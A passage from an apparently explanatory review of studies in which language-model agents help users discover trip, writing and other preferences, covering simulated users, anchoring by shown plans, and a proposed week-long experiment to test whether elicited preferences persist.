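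A more flexible simulated user wouldn't solve this. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) represents a person's wants as a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. That is more realistic than a fixed value function, but researchers would still have to decide what makes the goals change and how quickly, which is what we would want to learn from people.

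### People who don't yet know what they want

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, simulate a user who starts with only a vague idea. The user's wants form a tree that runs from general to specific. For instance, someone who asks for a poem about an animal may want it to be about a pet and, more specifically, a cat. The user can't mention the cat until the conversation has brought it up. Asking "what kind of animal?" doesn't help the user work out what they want, but a poem about a dog may help them realise that they want a pet.

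The researchers trained two small language models to help users discover what they wanted. Each model was rewarded for every want the simulated user discovered and penalized for long replies. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 out of 100 for discovery, compared with 39.0 for the same model given only written instructions to do this. It also used about a third less text. But training the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't improve its score in technical writing.

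Before training, the written instructions lowered Llama's discovery score in all three types of task, because Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Qwen offered concrete options, and its score rose or stayed the same. However, the simulation's rules make open questions fail and let questions that name the right option succeed, so asking "Would you like it to be about a cat?" works as well as showing the user a poem about one. On this evidence, being concrete matters more than whether the agent asks or shows.

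Kim and colleagues also ran a study in which 75 people wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for the version with written instructions. If the groups were of equal size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. People who used the trained version also tended to finish sooner. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

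The training assumes that people never abandon a preference once they discover it. To check this, the researchers used a language model to flag possible changes of mind in the 75 conversations, then read the flagged ones themselves. They found real reversals in four (5%), such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%.

Few studies have counted how often real people contradict themselves while working with a language model, and the number here is reassuringly low. It is probably an underestimate, though, because the researchers didn't read the conversations that the model hadn't flagged, and people can change their minds without saying so. The task also took only about 15 minutes on average, and someone who still wants a rhyming poem after 15 minutes may not want one the next day.

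### Do the plans themselves anchor people?

A person who reacts to a plan may be revealing what they already wanted, or the plan may be giving them the idea. Kim and colleagues accept that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction. Their simulation leaves out this influence because the assistant can bring up only wants already in the tree. They also cite research on fixation, which finds that people struggle to think of alternatives once they have seen a complete, polished result.

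The simulated user in ReSHAPE can't be anchored by the plans it sees either, so the study measures the benefit of showing plans but omits one of the likely drawbacks. That drawback could be considerable, because the agent was told to pick plans it considered worth recommending when it showed them singly. A real traveller would have seen ten trips chosen to fit the agent's idea of what they wanted.

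But questions can anchor people too. In the rent survey described earlier, people's answers moved towards amounts that the researchers had merely mentioned. "Would you pay €200 for a better hotel?" suggests a price just as a €200 hotel on the screen does. A plan also has many other details that might influence what a person asks for, much as the dietitians asked for bullet points after reading answers that used them. Unlike the question, though, a plan shows people what they would get for the money.

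An agent could reduce the risk by showing plans that differ in only one respect, which is roughly what the paired method in ReSHAPE does. Both plans break the same condition by about the same amount, but only one offers something in return. If the user accepts that one and rejects the other, the agent has evidence that the compensation made the difference. But Gemini ended up with a trade-off between two things the user cared about in only 28 of the 88 tasks, and even then it could pick the less important trade-off. In the Savannah task, it concluded that the user would accept more cuisines for better ratings, which mattered to them a little, but they mainly wanted cheaper meals in return.

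### An experiment that would answer the question

Existing trip-planning studies would need only a second session to test whether people's preferences last. In *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), 12 people planned day trips with a language model that turned their remarks into scores and a solver that built the route. They could revise their preferences after seeing the route. They found the system easier and more efficient than using Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT together, but they filled in the questionnaire straight after each 20-minute task.

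Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who are planning their own trips and randomly assigning each person to one of three agents. The first agent would ask about one feature at a time, the second would ask about trade-offs, and the third would show plans. Each person would give ten answers or reactions, and the agent would use these to write a specification.

Everyone would then choose one trip from each of 20 pairs of new trips, where one trip fits their specification and the other doesn't, and would repeat the exercise with the same pairs a week later. A few pairs should appear twice in each session to measure response noise. Half the people in each group should skip the first round, because seeing 40 trips would teach the people who had only answered questions what was available.

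Suppose that on the first day, people who had seen plans chose the trip that fitted their specification 80% of the time, and people who had answered questions did so 65% of the time. If the figures a week later were 78% and 64%, showing plans would have revealed more of people's preferences, and those preferences would have lasted. If they were 66% and 64%, most of the advantage of showing plans would have been temporary. Researchers would need about 290 people per group to reliably detect a difference between 70% and 80% if each person made one choice, but fewer if each made 20.

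The researchers should also randomly vary whether people see expensive or cheap trips first, and whether the questions mention high or low prices. Someone who has looked at expensive hotels may still want one a week later, so a preference can last even if the agent created it. If people who saw expensive trips first still chose more expensive trips a week later than people who saw cheap ones first, the second session would be measuring how long an anchor lasts as well as what people had discovered about themselves.
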